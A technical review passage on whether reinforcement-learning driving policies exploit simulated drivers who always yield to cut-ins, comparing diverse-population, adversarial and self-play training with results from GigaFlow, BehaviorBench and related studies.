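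To measure how real drivers respond to cut-ins, Sultan, Brackstone and colleagues, in *Modeling the dynamic cut-in situation*, drove a car with a rear-facing radar into the space ahead of other drivers on a British motorway. The radar measured how far and how quickly each driver restored the original gap. Waymo's cars record the traffic around them ten times a second, so a company with such a fleet could collect the same measurements whenever one of its cars merges.

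A robotaxi may drive assertively because its engineers chose that style, and other drivers may be willing to make room, so assertiveness alone is not evidence of an exploit. No deployed car is known to have learned to push in by exploiting simulated drivers.

### What could happen to an exploit among people

None of these studies tested how real drivers respond to a policy that had been shown to exploit its simulator. Scarì and colleagues came closest, but their automated car used a planner with a built-in human model, and nobody had shown that the planner depended on a flaw in simulated traffic. They reviewed earlier tests with people and found that most were meant only to show that a planner could run in real time. In one of the most thorough, each of the 24 participants met the automated car just three times.

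Any claim about how far behaviour learned in simulation has the same effect on real drivers is an inference. When a policy tries to cut in front of a real driver as it learned to do in simulation, the driver may yield, the manoeuvre may fail safely, or it may cause a conflict.

Many people would probably yield. Sadigh and colleagues' participants slowed for the car that merged in front of them, and the drivers in the 38 near-crashes all braked in time. Those near-crashes were among 685 dangerous cut-ins, of which three (0.4%) ended in a crash. If a policy's cut-ins led to crashes at that rate, pushing in would earn an average of about 97 points under Tang's reward, still more than the 78 for waiting.

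In that case the manoeuvre would be legitimate reliance, not an exploit. But the 0.4% describes gaps that human drivers chose, in events the original study selected for their severity. A policy trained with simulated drivers that react instantly behind it may choose much smaller gaps, including some that leave a person no time to respond.

If the other driver does not yield, a cut-in fails safely when the ego vehicle gives up. The car loses time, and in dense traffic it might miss its exit. Sadigh's group showed that a planner can retreat from a distracted driver, but they had given it a model for recognising one. Training only with followers who brake gives a policy no incentive to learn to back out once the car is partly in their lane. It might still back out, because avoiding other cars is a general skill, or a separate safety system might intervene.

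A conflict is most likely when the follower reacts late and the ego vehicle does not correct its mistake. Nearly two-thirds of the reconstructed near-crashes would have become collisions if the follower had done nothing. Distraction, which IDM does not model, contributed to about 6% of the 685 events.

A conflict also does not have to end in a crash, since the follower may avoid one by emergency braking.

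## Does training among varied or hostile drivers prevent it?

Training among varied or hostile drivers can remove an exploit only if the exploit fails against some of those drivers. In simulation, such training reduces crashes, even in kinds of traffic that the policy never trained in. But the experiments measured crashes and completed journeys, not forced cut-ins, so they do not show whether the policies stopped relying on other drivers to brake. The same training can also make a policy too cautious.

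### The average driver and the worst driver

When a training population contains several types of driver, the designer has to decide how to combine the results. Let J(π, d) be the average total reward that policy π earns among drivers of type d. The designer can aim for the best average or for the best result against the worst driver:

Average case: choose π to maximise Σ w(d) × J(π, d)

Worst case: choose π to maximise the minimum of J(π, d) over all d in D

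Here w(d) is the share of type d in the population, and D is the set of drivers the designer allows. A rare driver barely affects the average but can determine the worst case, while a driver the designer leaves out affects neither.

Suppose 95% of drivers always yield and 5% never do. As in the earlier merging calculation, a successful forced merge scores 100 points, a crash scores −500 and waiting scores 60.

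| Behaviour | Driver yields | Driver refuses | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always force | 100 | −500 | 70 | −500 |
| Always wait | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Identify the driver, then choose | 100 | 60 | 98 | 60 |

If the policy cannot tell the drivers apart, average-case training teaches it to force every merge, and it crashes in the 5% of merges where the driver refuses to yield. It meets many such drivers in training, but they are too small a share to change the result. Worst-case training teaches it to wait every time, so it never crashes, but it scores 40 points less than it could have with each of the 95% of drivers who would have let it in.

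A policy that could identify each driver's type first would average 98 points. Its worst result would be the same as that of always waiting, so worst-case training alone does not reward identifying drivers. Average-case training does, even when the identification is imperfect. A policy that misidentified a fifth of the refusing drivers as yielding would still average about 92 points and crash in 1% of merges.

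The designer can also change the share of each type of driver in training. If 10% of the simulated drivers refuse, which is above the break-even point of about 7%, the policy would learn to wait, even if only 5% of real drivers refuse. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) favour a compromise in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* called conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst share of cases. If the designer counts only the worst half of the drivers in the example, forcing earns an average of 40 points and waiting still earns 60.

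Worst-case training works well here because a safe gap eventually opens. If traffic is so dense that no safe gap ever opens, a policy trained this way never merges, because waiting gives a reward of zero while forcing a merge still risks a reward of −500.

### Identifying the driver before merging

Identifying drivers helps only if they behave differently before the ego vehicle commits. In their 2019 merging study, Bouton and colleagues simulated drivers whose behavior differs that early. Between 10 and 14 cars drove at about 5 m/s on 150 m of main road, some less than 2 m apart. The ego vehicle had to join them from a slip road at a fixed merge point, and it controlled only its acceleration.

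The main-road drivers follow C-IDM, the cooperative variant of IDM. Its cooperation level c runs from 0, for drivers who ignore the merging car until it is in front of them, to 1, for fully cooperative ones. Each driver estimates how long it will take to reach the merge point, t_main, and how long the merging car will take, t_merge, if both hold their speeds. The driver treats the merging car as the car ahead, and makes room for it, if

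t_merge < c × t_main.

At c = 0.5, for example, the driver yields only if the merging car will take less than half as long. Otherwise it follows ordinary IDM.

The study drew each driver's c evenly between 0 and 1. If the ego vehicle is four seconds from the merge point and a main-road driver is five seconds away, the driver yields only if c is above 0.8, as it is for one driver in five. If the ego vehicle speeds up to arrive in 2.5 seconds, half of the drivers yield. A policy could therefore learn to rush at the merge point, which would be an exploit if real drivers did not respond to speed this way. This example shows how a varied population can itself create an exploit, though the study does not report whether any policy learned this one.

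The ego vehicle cannot observe c, so one version of the policy receives an estimate. For each nearby driver, a separate program tracks θ, the probability that the driver is cooperative, and updates it with Bayes' rule after each observation:

new θ = P₁θ / [P₁θ + P₀(1 − θ)]

P₁ is the likelihood of the driver's latest position and speed if c is 1, and P₀ is the likelihood if c is 0. The program calculates each by simulating the latest step with that value of c and comparing the predicted position and speed with the actual ones, allowing for typical errors of 1 m and 1 m/s.

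Suppose that over half a second a cooperative driver would have slowed by 1 m/s, an uncooperative one would have held its speed, and the actual driver slowed by 0.8 m/s. Based on speed alone, P₁ is about 1.35 times P₀, and θ rises from 50% to 57%. Two seconds of similar evidence would raise θ to 77%. In the earlier example, waiting two seconds to learn for certain whether the driver was cooperative would reduce the average from 98 points to about 89, still well above the 70 points for forcing.

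Bouton and colleagues compared seven ways of controlling the ego vehicle, each in 1,000 merges into dense traffic. Three were learned policies, and four were versions of a search planner, which simulates many possible futures before each move.

| Controller | What it used about cooperation | Collisions | Speed and time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Nothing | About 2% | Fast, with few time-outs |
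| Learned policy | Estimated levels | About 0.6% | Fast, with few time-outs |
| Learned policy | True levels | About 0.6% | Fast, with few time-outs |
| Search planner | True levels | None | Slower, with many time-outs |
| Search planner | Assumed c = 1 for everyone | Well above 1% | Fastest |
| Search planner | Assumed c = 0.5 for everyone | Well above 1% | In between |
| Search planner | Assumed c = 0 for everyone | Well above 1% | Slowest, with the most time-outs |

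The planner that assumed no cooperation often failed to merge within the 50-second limit, like the worst-case policy in dense traffic. It also crashed often, so that assumption did not make it safe.

The learned policies' collisions partly reflect the reward, which was +1 for reaching a goal 50 m beyond the merge point and -1 for a collision, with a discount factor of 0.95 per half-second step. If the car covers those 50 m at 5 m/s, pushing in has a higher expected reward than waiting five seconds as long as fewer than about one attempt in ten ends in a crash. Under Tang's reward, the limit for the same wait was one attempt in 27.

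These results come from favourable conditions. The program that estimated cooperation used the simulator's own driver model to make its predictions, and the test drivers came from the same range as the training drivers. The drivers varied in whether they made room early, but all of them noticed the car in front.

Ordinary IDM drivers, who ignore cars in the next lane, give a policy even less to go on.

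### Learning from an adversary

A designer cannot list every way a driver might behave, so robust adversarial reinforcement learning, a method from Pinto and colleagues, trains an adversary to find the difficult cases. The adversary receives the policy's reward with the sign reversed. The policy trains for a while against a fixed adversary, and then the adversary trains against a fixed policy. This process is meant to approximate the worst-case formula, with the adversary standing in for the worst d.

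The researchers tested the method on five simulated machines, including a hopping leg and a two-legged runner. The adversary pushed them at chosen points. On four of the five tasks, the resulting policies earned a higher average reward than policies trained without an adversary, even when nothing pushed them during the test. Each comparison used 50 training runs with different starting settings.

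Pinto and colleagues describe ordinary reinforcement learning as training with an adversary of zero strength. A simulated follower who always brakes for a cut-in is close to that. An adversary with too much force can always make the policy fail, so the policy learns nothing. The designer's limit on the adversary's strength therefore has the same role as D. The adversary and the policy also have to improve at a similar pace. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can learn faster than the policy, which leads to excessive attacks and unstable training.

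A policy can also overfit to its adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops or changes direction.

Suppose a policy learns to merge against an adversarial follower that speeds up whenever the ego vehicle draws alongside. The policy can learn to drop back and merge behind the follower, but this habit would fail against one that slows down to block the space. As in rock-paper-scissors, every fixed strategy may have a reply that beats it, so the policy needs to prepare for a mixture of adversaries.

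Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained one policy against several adversaries. Each episode used one adversary, chosen at random, and the other adversaries did not learn from that episode. They relied on random starting settings and chance during training to make the adversaries differ, and did not reward them for differing.

To test for overfitting, the researchers ran each policy against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others, while policies trained with three were generally robust to new adversaries. The researchers also tested the policies with unfamiliar combinations of friction. The table gives the average reward across ten training runs.

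| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random mass and friction | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Three adversaries gave better results than one on all three robots, although the gain on Ant was only 2%. On Hopper, performance rose with up to three adversaries and then began to fall as more were added, possibly because they shared a fixed number of episodes and each got less practice. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) reports better results from updating only the few most damaging adversaries. Updating all of them produced a policy that did poorly even against the worst adversary in its own training group.

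Average-case training, the last row of the table, gave the best results on two robots but did worse than no variation at all on Half-Cheetah, where the policy became good at low friction and poor elsewhere. A driving policy that forces its way in front of the 95% of drivers who yield, and accepts crashes with the rest, makes the same kind of trade. Choosing a better friction range solved the problem for Half-Cheetah, so the outcome depended on how the designer set up the variation.

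These adversaries disturbed the robot's own movements, whereas another driver has a journey to complete and does not gain from every loss the ego vehicle suffers. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied the method to a car, using an adversary that interfered with steering and acceleration. Under attack, policies from zero-sum training received about as much reward as the baseline. There were fewer failures with a version in which the adversary's reward was not simply the reverse of the policy's.

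### Hostile drivers in simulated traffic

Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to IDM traffic. They first trained a policy among IDM cars in the motorway simulator highway-env, then froze it and trained a hostile driver to make it crash. Finally, they trained a new policy among the hostile drivers.

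The hostile driver earned 1 point if only the ego vehicle crashed and 0.5 if both crashed, and lost 1 point if only the hostile driver crashed. The new policy earned more reward and lasted longer than the original over 100 test runs among hostile drivers.

This shows that a policy from IDM traffic has weaknesses that further training can reduce, but it does not show that pushing in is one of them. The study gives no collision rates and does not describe how the policies entered gaps. It also trained the final policy against adversaries that no longer changed, a setup that Pinto and colleagues warn can lead to overfitting. The half point for a shared crash rewards a hostile driver for ramming the ego vehicle, so some of the attacks may have borne little resemblance to how people drive.

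A single hostile driver may also find only one weakness. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) trained an adversary to drive in front of a car under test and make that car rear-end it. The adversary settled on one method in each training run, and the method differed between runs. In one run, it repeatedly sped up and slowed down, then braked as the following car accelerated towards it. In another, it slowed almost to its minimum speed, accelerated to its maximum, then braked as the following car caught up.

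Tests with the adversaries produced 11,243 collisions in 100,000 episodes. Of these, 11,227 involved a follower trained by imitation and 16 involved one trained by reinforcement learning. Earlier ten-hour tests with hand-written manoeuvres had produced no collisions for either follower. Hostile traffic is therefore a good way to look for faults, but training against one adversary may expose a policy to only one fault.

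The best evidence that hostile training helps in unfamiliar traffic comes from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which presents a method called ADV-0. It starts from recorded scenes and generates several possible paths for another car. It estimates the reward J that the current policy would earn against each one, and picks path k with a probability proportional to

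exp(−J_k / τ).

The setting τ adjusts how hostile the traffic is. When τ is near zero, the method almost always picks the most damaging path, as in worst-case training, and when τ is high, it picks almost at random. The policy did best at a middle value, 0.1. The method also retrains the path generator as the policy improves, so the attacks keep targeting the policy's current weaknesses.

The researchers tested policies from each kind of training in five kinds of traffic: log replay, ADV-0 attacks and three other sets of attacks. The table shows the crash rate, averaged over six learning algorithms.

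| Training traffic | Log replay | Heuristic attacks | SAGE attacks | CAT attacks | ADV-0 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 20.9% | 31.0% | 33.9% | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1% | 27.9% | 31.2% | 31.1% | 33.1% |
| CAT attacks | 18.3% | 26.1% | 30.7% | 31.3% | 33.2% |
| ADV-0 attacks | 15.9% | 21.7% | 26.3% | 27.1% | 28.9% |

Policies that trained with ADV-0 crashed least in every column, including ordinary replayed traffic. In replayed traffic they also completed 74% of their routes, compared with 69% for policies trained on replay alone. This looks like a general improvement in avoiding collisions, because policies that had only learned to handle their own attackers would each have done best in their own column.

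The attacking car follows a path that the generator chose before the episode, so it cannot respond to the ego vehicle. It resembles a hostile version of log replay, and a policy trained against it cannot learn when a driver would make room. The comparison also includes no policy trained only among IDM cars, so it does not measure how well hostile training would correct a policy that had learned to rely on those cars.

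### Attacks with a way out

An adversary rewarded for crashes may cause crashes that nobody could avoid. Kuutti and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the adversary drove into its target from behind at high speed. To keep their own adversary plausible, they limited its speed and capped its braking at 6 m/s².

Unavoidable crashes teach a policy little, because every action has the same bad result. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue that such crashes can also push the policy towards extreme caution. When a following driver refuses to brake for a cut-in, however, the ego vehicle can still avoid the crash by waiting. Hostile training for merges needs attacks like this, which punish a forced merge but leave a safe alternative.

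Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, build this condition into the training. One policy, the teacher, controls some of the cars and tries to make another policy, the student, crash. The teacher then has to drive through the same scene itself without a collision. Its reward is

student's collisions − teacher's collisions + β × realism,

where realism measures how closely the scene resembles recorded driving and β sets its weight. The student earns reward for avoiding collisions and for driving realistically. As the student improves, the old scenes stop earning the teacher anything, so it has to find new ones.

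The teacher could cheat by attacking only when the student is driving and cooperating when the teacher drives the same car. To prevent this, the researchers record the attacking cars' movements in one run and replay them in the other, so that both policies face the same attack.

The researchers tested the student on more than 100 hand-designed motorway scenes with dangers such as aggressive cut-ins and sudden braking. The student collided in 8.2% of them, compared with 12.7% for a policy trained with an earlier adversarial method and 26.7% for one trained by imitation with an added penalty for collisions. It had no collisions in ordinary motorway traffic. In another experiment, the researchers removed parts of the teacher's reward.

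| Scenes the teacher had to produce | Collisions in ordinary traffic | Collisions in dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 2.48% | 16.37% |
| Difficult and solvable | 2.33% | 18.62% |
| Difficult and realistic | 1.75% | 2.14% |
| Difficult, solvable and realistic | 0.00% | 8.78% |

When the training scenes did not have to be solvable, the student crashed least in the dangerous test scenes but drove badly in ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues call it overly cautious and describe unnecessary, extreme evasive manoeuvres. A designer who looked only at the dangerous test scenes would have chosen this student. When the training scenes did not have to be realistic, they became so extreme that training on them helped little, even in the dangerous test scenes.

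Solvable scenes did not always prevent timid driving. The researchers also used the teacher's scenes to train two complete driving systems, which worked from simulated laser scans. On ordinary motorways, one travelled almost exactly as far as an expert planner, but the other covered 38% less distance than the expert and 35% less than the same system trained on ordinary motorway scenes. Neither system collided in the tests, so collision rates alone would not have shown this difference.

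Mei and colleagues instead check each generated scene by having a hand-written expert policy drive through it, and they retrain the generator to favor scenes that the policy survives. This reduced the share of unsolvable scenes from about 4% to 0.1%, while the remaining scenes stayed about as dangerous.

| Training traffic | Crashes in ordinary scenes | Route completed in ordinary scenes | Crashes in hostile scenes |
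|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% |
| Unrestricted attacks | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% |
| Solvable attacks | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% |

Solvable attacks gave the best averages, but their advantage over unrestricted attacks in ordinary crashes was smaller than the variation between training runs. Unrestricted attacks also didn't make the policy timid, since it completed more of its route than after training on replay. Only 4% of scenes were unsolvable, which may have been too few to do much harm. Choosing scenes in which the current policy was likely to fail helped more, cutting ordinary crashes to 11.8%.

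The expert is also given the exact future path of every other car, so a scene it survives may still be impossible for a policy that has to predict those paths. In a merge, a follower who looks cooperative and then refuses to yield at the last moment would pass this check, because the expert would have the follower's path in advance and would wait. Training on many such followers could teach a policy never to expect other drivers to yield.

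### Variety that changes nothing

Simulated drivers can seem varied and still share a behavior that a policy can exploit. In the dense-traffic study by Saxena and colleagues, the drivers differed in how willing they were to make room, but all of them yielded to a car directly in front. In a harder set of tests, half of the cars also stopped and started at random.

In those tests, the learned policy succeeded in 85.5% of episodes among cooperative drivers, 87% among mixed drivers and 80% among aggressive drivers. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the mix of drivers does not affect the policy, but the drivers' shared response to a car in front would explain the result equally well. The variation among drivers was large enough to affect a planner that relied on predicting other cars' movements. Its success rate fell from 99% among cooperative drivers to 81% among aggressive ones, though success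 was defined more leniently for that planner.

The timid, normal and aggressive IDM drivers described earlier share a weakness: all three brake at the simulator's limit after a close cut-in. Randomising their settings would expose a policy to thousands of different followers but wouldn't give it a reason to stop pushing in. Tang's staged training went further by adding earlier versions of the policy to the traffic, which changed how the other cars made decisions as well as their settings.

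One remedy is to reward differences in behaviour directly. *MAPLE* (2026) trains a group of planners to control the surrounding cars and gives a higher reward when their driving differs on measures such as average acceleration, jerk, the shortest time to a collision and the timing of lane changes. These measures test variety better than a list of settings does, but drivers could differ on all of them and still brake immediately for every cut-in. The reward also favours differences that are safe and obey the rules, which would tend to exclude a distracted driver in the car behind.

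Distelzweig and colleagues produce aggressive, normal and cautious drivers from a single self-play network by changing its reward weights. Even the aggressive drivers may not expose a forced merge as unsafe, because they may still brake to avoid a crash once the ego vehicle is in front of them.

For the cut-in, the simulated followers need to vary in how soon and how hard they brake, and in whether they brake at all. Adding the late and unresponsive followers suggested earlier for testing would provide this variety in training. If they matched the other drivers in speed and spacing, the policy could not identify them by an irrelevant habit, such as driving faster. The designer would still have to decide how common each type should be, without good data on how often real drivers fail to brake.

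## Does self-play prevent it?

Self-play removes the simulated driver who always gives way, because copies of the policy drive the other cars and can learn not to yield. But self-play alone does not prepare the policy for drivers who differ from those copies. In simulation, one self-play policy drove well among rule-based cars it had not encountered before, while another collided eight times as often among such cars as among its own copies.

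### When the other driver can learn

In the earlier merging example, the policy earns 100 points for going first, 60 for giving way and −500 for a crash. In self-play, a copy of the policy drives the car on the main road and earns the same rewards.

Suppose most copies give way early in training. Pushing in then scores higher than giving way, so training makes it more common. But both cars use the same network, so the main-road driver becomes pushier too, and some attempts end in crashes. Once more than 6.7% of drivers press on, the value of pushing in, 100 − 600p, falls below 60 and giving way becomes the better choice. An IDM driver would keep braking however often the policy pushed in.

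Self-play also gives the policy practice at recovering from failed attempts. *DriveZero* and other systems that train among replayed or IDM cars have to add situations that require recovery by hand. In one illustrated comparison in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), two driving systems start too close to the edge of the road. The self-play system slows down and steers back into its lane, while the imitation-trained one drifts off the road. The same kind of practice may help a policy back out of a failed cut-in.

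If the copies had no way to decide who goes first, training might settle near the 6.7% share. Each driver would then average 60 points, and about one encounter in 225 would end in a crash. The copies can do better by using any visible difference between the two cars to decide the order. Under the rule "the merging car goes first", one driver earns 100 points, the other earns 60 and nobody crashes, so a policy that drives in both roles averages 80. Such a rule can emerge without being programmed, because a slight early preference for one order makes that order safer, which strengthens the preference.

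Self-play can produce a right-of-way rule that works in training because every driver there follows it, whether or not people do. If the rule were "the merging car goes first", the original problem would return, since the main-road driver would brake for every merging car. The opposite rule, that the main-road car goes first, is just as stable in training. Two policies that learned different rules can each drive perfectly among copies of themselves and still fail to coordinate when they meet.

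| Merging driver's rule | Main-road driver's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merging car first | Merging car first | Smooth merge |
| Main-road car first | Main-road car first | Smooth merge |
| Merging car first | Main-road car first | Both press on |
| Main-road car first | Merging car first | Both wait |

Self-play has a better guarantee in two-player zero-sum games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It does not always reach an equilibrium in these games, but if it does, the resulting strategy earns at least a fixed minimum on average against any opponent. An unfamiliar opponent can do no better against that strategy, on average, than a copy of it would.

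Driving is not zero-sum. In the example, the two drivers' points add up to 160 when one goes first and the other gives way, and to −1,000 when they crash, so a stranger who departs from the convention can lower both drivers' scores. A driving policy can be in perfect equilibrium with its copies and still have no guaranteed minimum score with other drivers.

### Signs of private conventions

Sisask and colleagues found behaviour that looks like a private convention. They built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if both held their speed. A line on the side road marked where its driver should give way, but the reward did not penalise ignoring it. Copies of the policy never collided in these scenes, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of them. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, which car went first changed in only one scene.

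Something other than the road marking evidently determined which copy went first. A person on the main road would usually expect the side-road car to wait. A policy that relies on main-road cars yielding could pull out in front of someone who does not intend to slow down.

The same policy also got into standoffs in CARLA, an open-source simulator with its own rule-based cars. It would pull out to pass a vehicle and meet an oncoming one. Both cars braked in time, but then neither made room for the other.

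Researchers can check for conventions through cross-play, in which policies from separate training runs drive together. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that its method kept its advantage in cross-play and among replayed cars. This is evidence against conventions that differ from run to run. But runs that share a reward and a simulator may all arrive at the same convention, which cross-play would not expose. According to *SPACeR* (2025), divergence from human behaviour remains one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads.

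### GigaFlow

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GigaFlow, an Apple system that runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. It cost roughly $8,000, at the team's figure of about $5 per million km. A single network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, and it was trained without any human driving data.

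The team used reward conditioning, which gives a policy its own reward weights as an input, to stop these copies from all behaving alike. Every road user draws its weights at random at the start of each episode. Each one gets 1 point for reaching a waypoint, but the penalty for a collision is between 0 and 3 points, depending on the draw, plus 0.1 points for each metre per second of speed. The weights for comfort, lane-keeping and stopping at red lights also vary. The network learns to drive well under any combination, so some cars drive cautiously and a few drive against the traffic.

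Each driver knows its own weights but not anyone else's, which makes a private convention less dependable. A main-road driver with a collision weight near zero has little reason to brake for a merging car, and may look the same as a driver who would brake. Results from Sisask and colleagues' version of the method suggest that the weights affect behaviour. Drivers in the lowest tenth of the range for collision weights would appear in about 19% of random pairs, but they were involved in 49% of collisions.

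The variety of GigaFlow's drivers is limited. *SHRED* (2026) points out that it comes mainly from conditioning inputs to one shared network. The cautious and aggressive drivers have different priorities but the same training, so they might share habits that remain however those inputs are set.

GigaFlow also includes drivers who behave erratically for reasons unrelated to their weights. Up to 5% of road users occasionally cannot see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. The policy learns from meeting these drivers, but not from their experience. A driver who cannot see the ego vehicle will not brake when it cuts in, and so comes close to the unresponsive follower that IDM traffic lacks.

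A rough calculation suggests that even a few such drivers could discourage pushing in. GigaFlow discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, so a waypoint reached five seconds later is worth 0.98 points. A driver with the highest collision weight loses 4 points for a crash at 10 m/s, and also loses the waypoint if the crash ends the trip. Pushing in then increases the expected reward only if fewer than about one follower in 300 fails to yield, compared with one in 27 under Tang's reward. If waiting means stopping, the driver also loses a small bonus for moving, which raises the limit to about one in 170. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not say how long each blind spell lasts, but if 5% of drivers were blind for a tenth of the time, one follower in 200 would be blind at any moment.

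In one test, the trained policy turned left across the path of an oncoming car if that car gave way, and waited if it kept coming. A policy that relied on every driver yielding would have turned both times. However, the oncoming car followed a script, and the test was an illustration that didn't measure a success rate.

### How GigaFlow did among other drivers

The team tested one policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of them. It beat the best earlier specialist on each.

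| Benchmark | Other cars | GigaFlow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three route sets | Rule-based, with scripted hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan Val14 | IDM, following lane centres | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | IDM, following recorded paths | 99.16 | 94.3 at most |

These results are good evidence against severe overfitting to self-play, because the policy had never trained among IDM cars. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also examined every collision on nuPlan and Waymax and judged its cause.

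| Judged cause | nuPlan: 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes | Waymax: 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid starting position or sensor error | 9 | 78 |
| Behaviour of other road users | 6 | 104 |
| Avoidable by the policy | 0 | 5 |

The team blames 104 Waymax collisions, 55.6% of the total, on unavoidable behaviour by IDM cars, such as swerving straight into the ego vehicle. These cars follow recorded paths, so they can move sideways into a space that the ego vehicle has since occupied. A copy of the policy might have swerved or braked. The team's classification does not separate collisions in which the ego vehicle had taken a reasonable position from those in which it had relied on the other car to make room. But the policy collided in only 0.4% of scenes overall, so even a generous estimate of the second kind would be small.

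The paper's summary describes the policy as driving "amidst human drivers", but no human driver reacted to it in any of these tests. In Waymax, the other cars followed routes that people had driven, and IDM set their speed. In nuPlan, the other cars started from recorded positions, and IDM controlled them after that. The team acknowledges that it worked entirely in simulation.

Another of its figures, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, is even weaker evidence of how the policy would handle unfamiliar drivers. For that test, the team surrounded the policy with copies of itself, gave every car weights that put safety first and reduced the randomness in the cars' movements. A convention that only the copies shared would work best under these conditions.

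The policy's driving also differs measurably from people's. GigaFlow scored 0.62 on a test of how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic. The recordings themselves score 0.72, and cars that never move score 0.50. The test does not measure how the policy responds when another driver cuts in front of it.

### BehaviorBench

Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench to test whether planners can cope with traffic they did not train in. It runs five planners in eight kinds of traffic: IDM cars, SMART agents, replayed cars, copies of a self-play policy, and reward-conditioned drivers in aggressive, normal, cautious and mixed versions. One of the planners is a self-play policy with fixed reward weights, so its copies all optimize the same reward, unlike GigaFlow's.

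The table shows the share of scenes in which the ego vehicle caused a collision. The researchers chose the 1,000 scenes from Waymo recordings for their dense traffic, crossing paths and close encounters.

| Driver of the ego vehicle | Self-play copies | IDM | SMART | Cautious | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 0.5% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | 21.2% |
| IDM | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 11.1% | 3.6% |
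| PDM-Closed | 0.9% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 6.9% | 3.1% |
| SMART | 3.5% | 14.3% | 4.3% | 35.7% | 8.7% |
| Hybrid | 0.3% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 11.5% |

The self-play policy caused eight times as many collisions among IDM cars as among its copies. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it overfitted to its training opponents. Part of the difference arises because the copies are easier to drive among than IDM cars. PDM-Closed and SMART, which never trained with the copies, also caused fewer collisions among them. But PDM-Closed's rate only doubled in IDM traffic and SMART's only quadrupled, so the self-play policy does seem to have adapted to its copies.

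The self-play policy's dependence on other drivers was clearest among replayed cars, although these cars also run into ego vehicles that a person would have let in. PDM-Closed looks far safer among replayed cars, partly because it attempts less. It reached its destination in 21% of those scenes, compared with 64% for the self-play policy.

BehaviorBench can catch some forced cut-ins that nuPlan's score misses. If the ego vehicle is hit from behind or from the side while changing lanes, the benchmark counts the collision as the ego vehicle's fault. A rear-end collision after the lane change is complete does not count. The published rates combine all types of at-fault collision, so they do not show how many came from forced cut-ins.

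The policy's behaviour does not seem to result from a lenient collision penalty. The policy earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.5 points for a collision, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed, so the penalty for a low-speed collision was small. Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a second policy, raising the fixed part of the penalty to 3 points and adding terms for comfort and lane-keeping. The gap between its results with its own copies and with IDM cars was even larger.

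More training did not close the gap either. The researchers tested both policies at intervals up to 100 billion steps of experience. Among copies, the collision rate stayed close to zero throughout. Among IDM cars, it was about ten times as high and did not improve steadily. This fits the idea of a private convention, because once the copies rarely collide, more practice among them provides little incentive to learn to handle other drivers.

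### A planner that does not wait for others to brake

Distelzweig and colleagues also propose a hybrid that limits how much the self-play policy can depend on other drivers. At each step, PDM-Closed checks its 15 lane-keeping plans over the next four seconds, assuming that the other cars hold their speed, and carries out the best one. The self-play policy takes over only if every plan would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. The planner then simulates the policy's eight most likely actions for one second each, under the same assumption, and picks the one that scores best.

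The hybrid reduced at-fault collisions among IDM cars from 4.0% to 0.8%. It also scored higher overall than the self-play policy in seven of the eight kinds of traffic, and slightly lower among cautious drivers. On nuPlan's Val14 scenes, the hybrid scored 92.5, about the same as PDM-Closed alone, while the self-play policy scored 67.2, largely because it drove uncomfortably and too close to other cars.

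The one-second check would miss the cut-in from the earlier worked example, because the follower is two seconds from contact. A longer forecast would catch it, but in the interactive scenes the planner's score fell as the researchers extended the forecast beyond one second. They attribute this to excessive caution, because the forecast assumes that nobody reacts to the ego vehicle. To avoid relying on other drivers, the hybrid must give up some merges that those drivers would have allowed.

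### Diversity or scale?

GigaFlow and BehaviorBench appear to disagree about whether self-play prepares a policy for other drivers, but they tested different policies in different scenes.

| | GigaFlow | BehaviorBench's self-play policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | Vary between drivers and hidden from others | The same for everyone |
| Training | 10¹² steps, about 9,500 years | 10¹¹ steps, about 320 years |
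| Network | 6 million parameters | 0.6 million parameters |
| Blind or erratic drivers | Yes | None described |
| Waymo scenes in the test | All 44,097 in the validation set | 1,000 chosen for difficulty |

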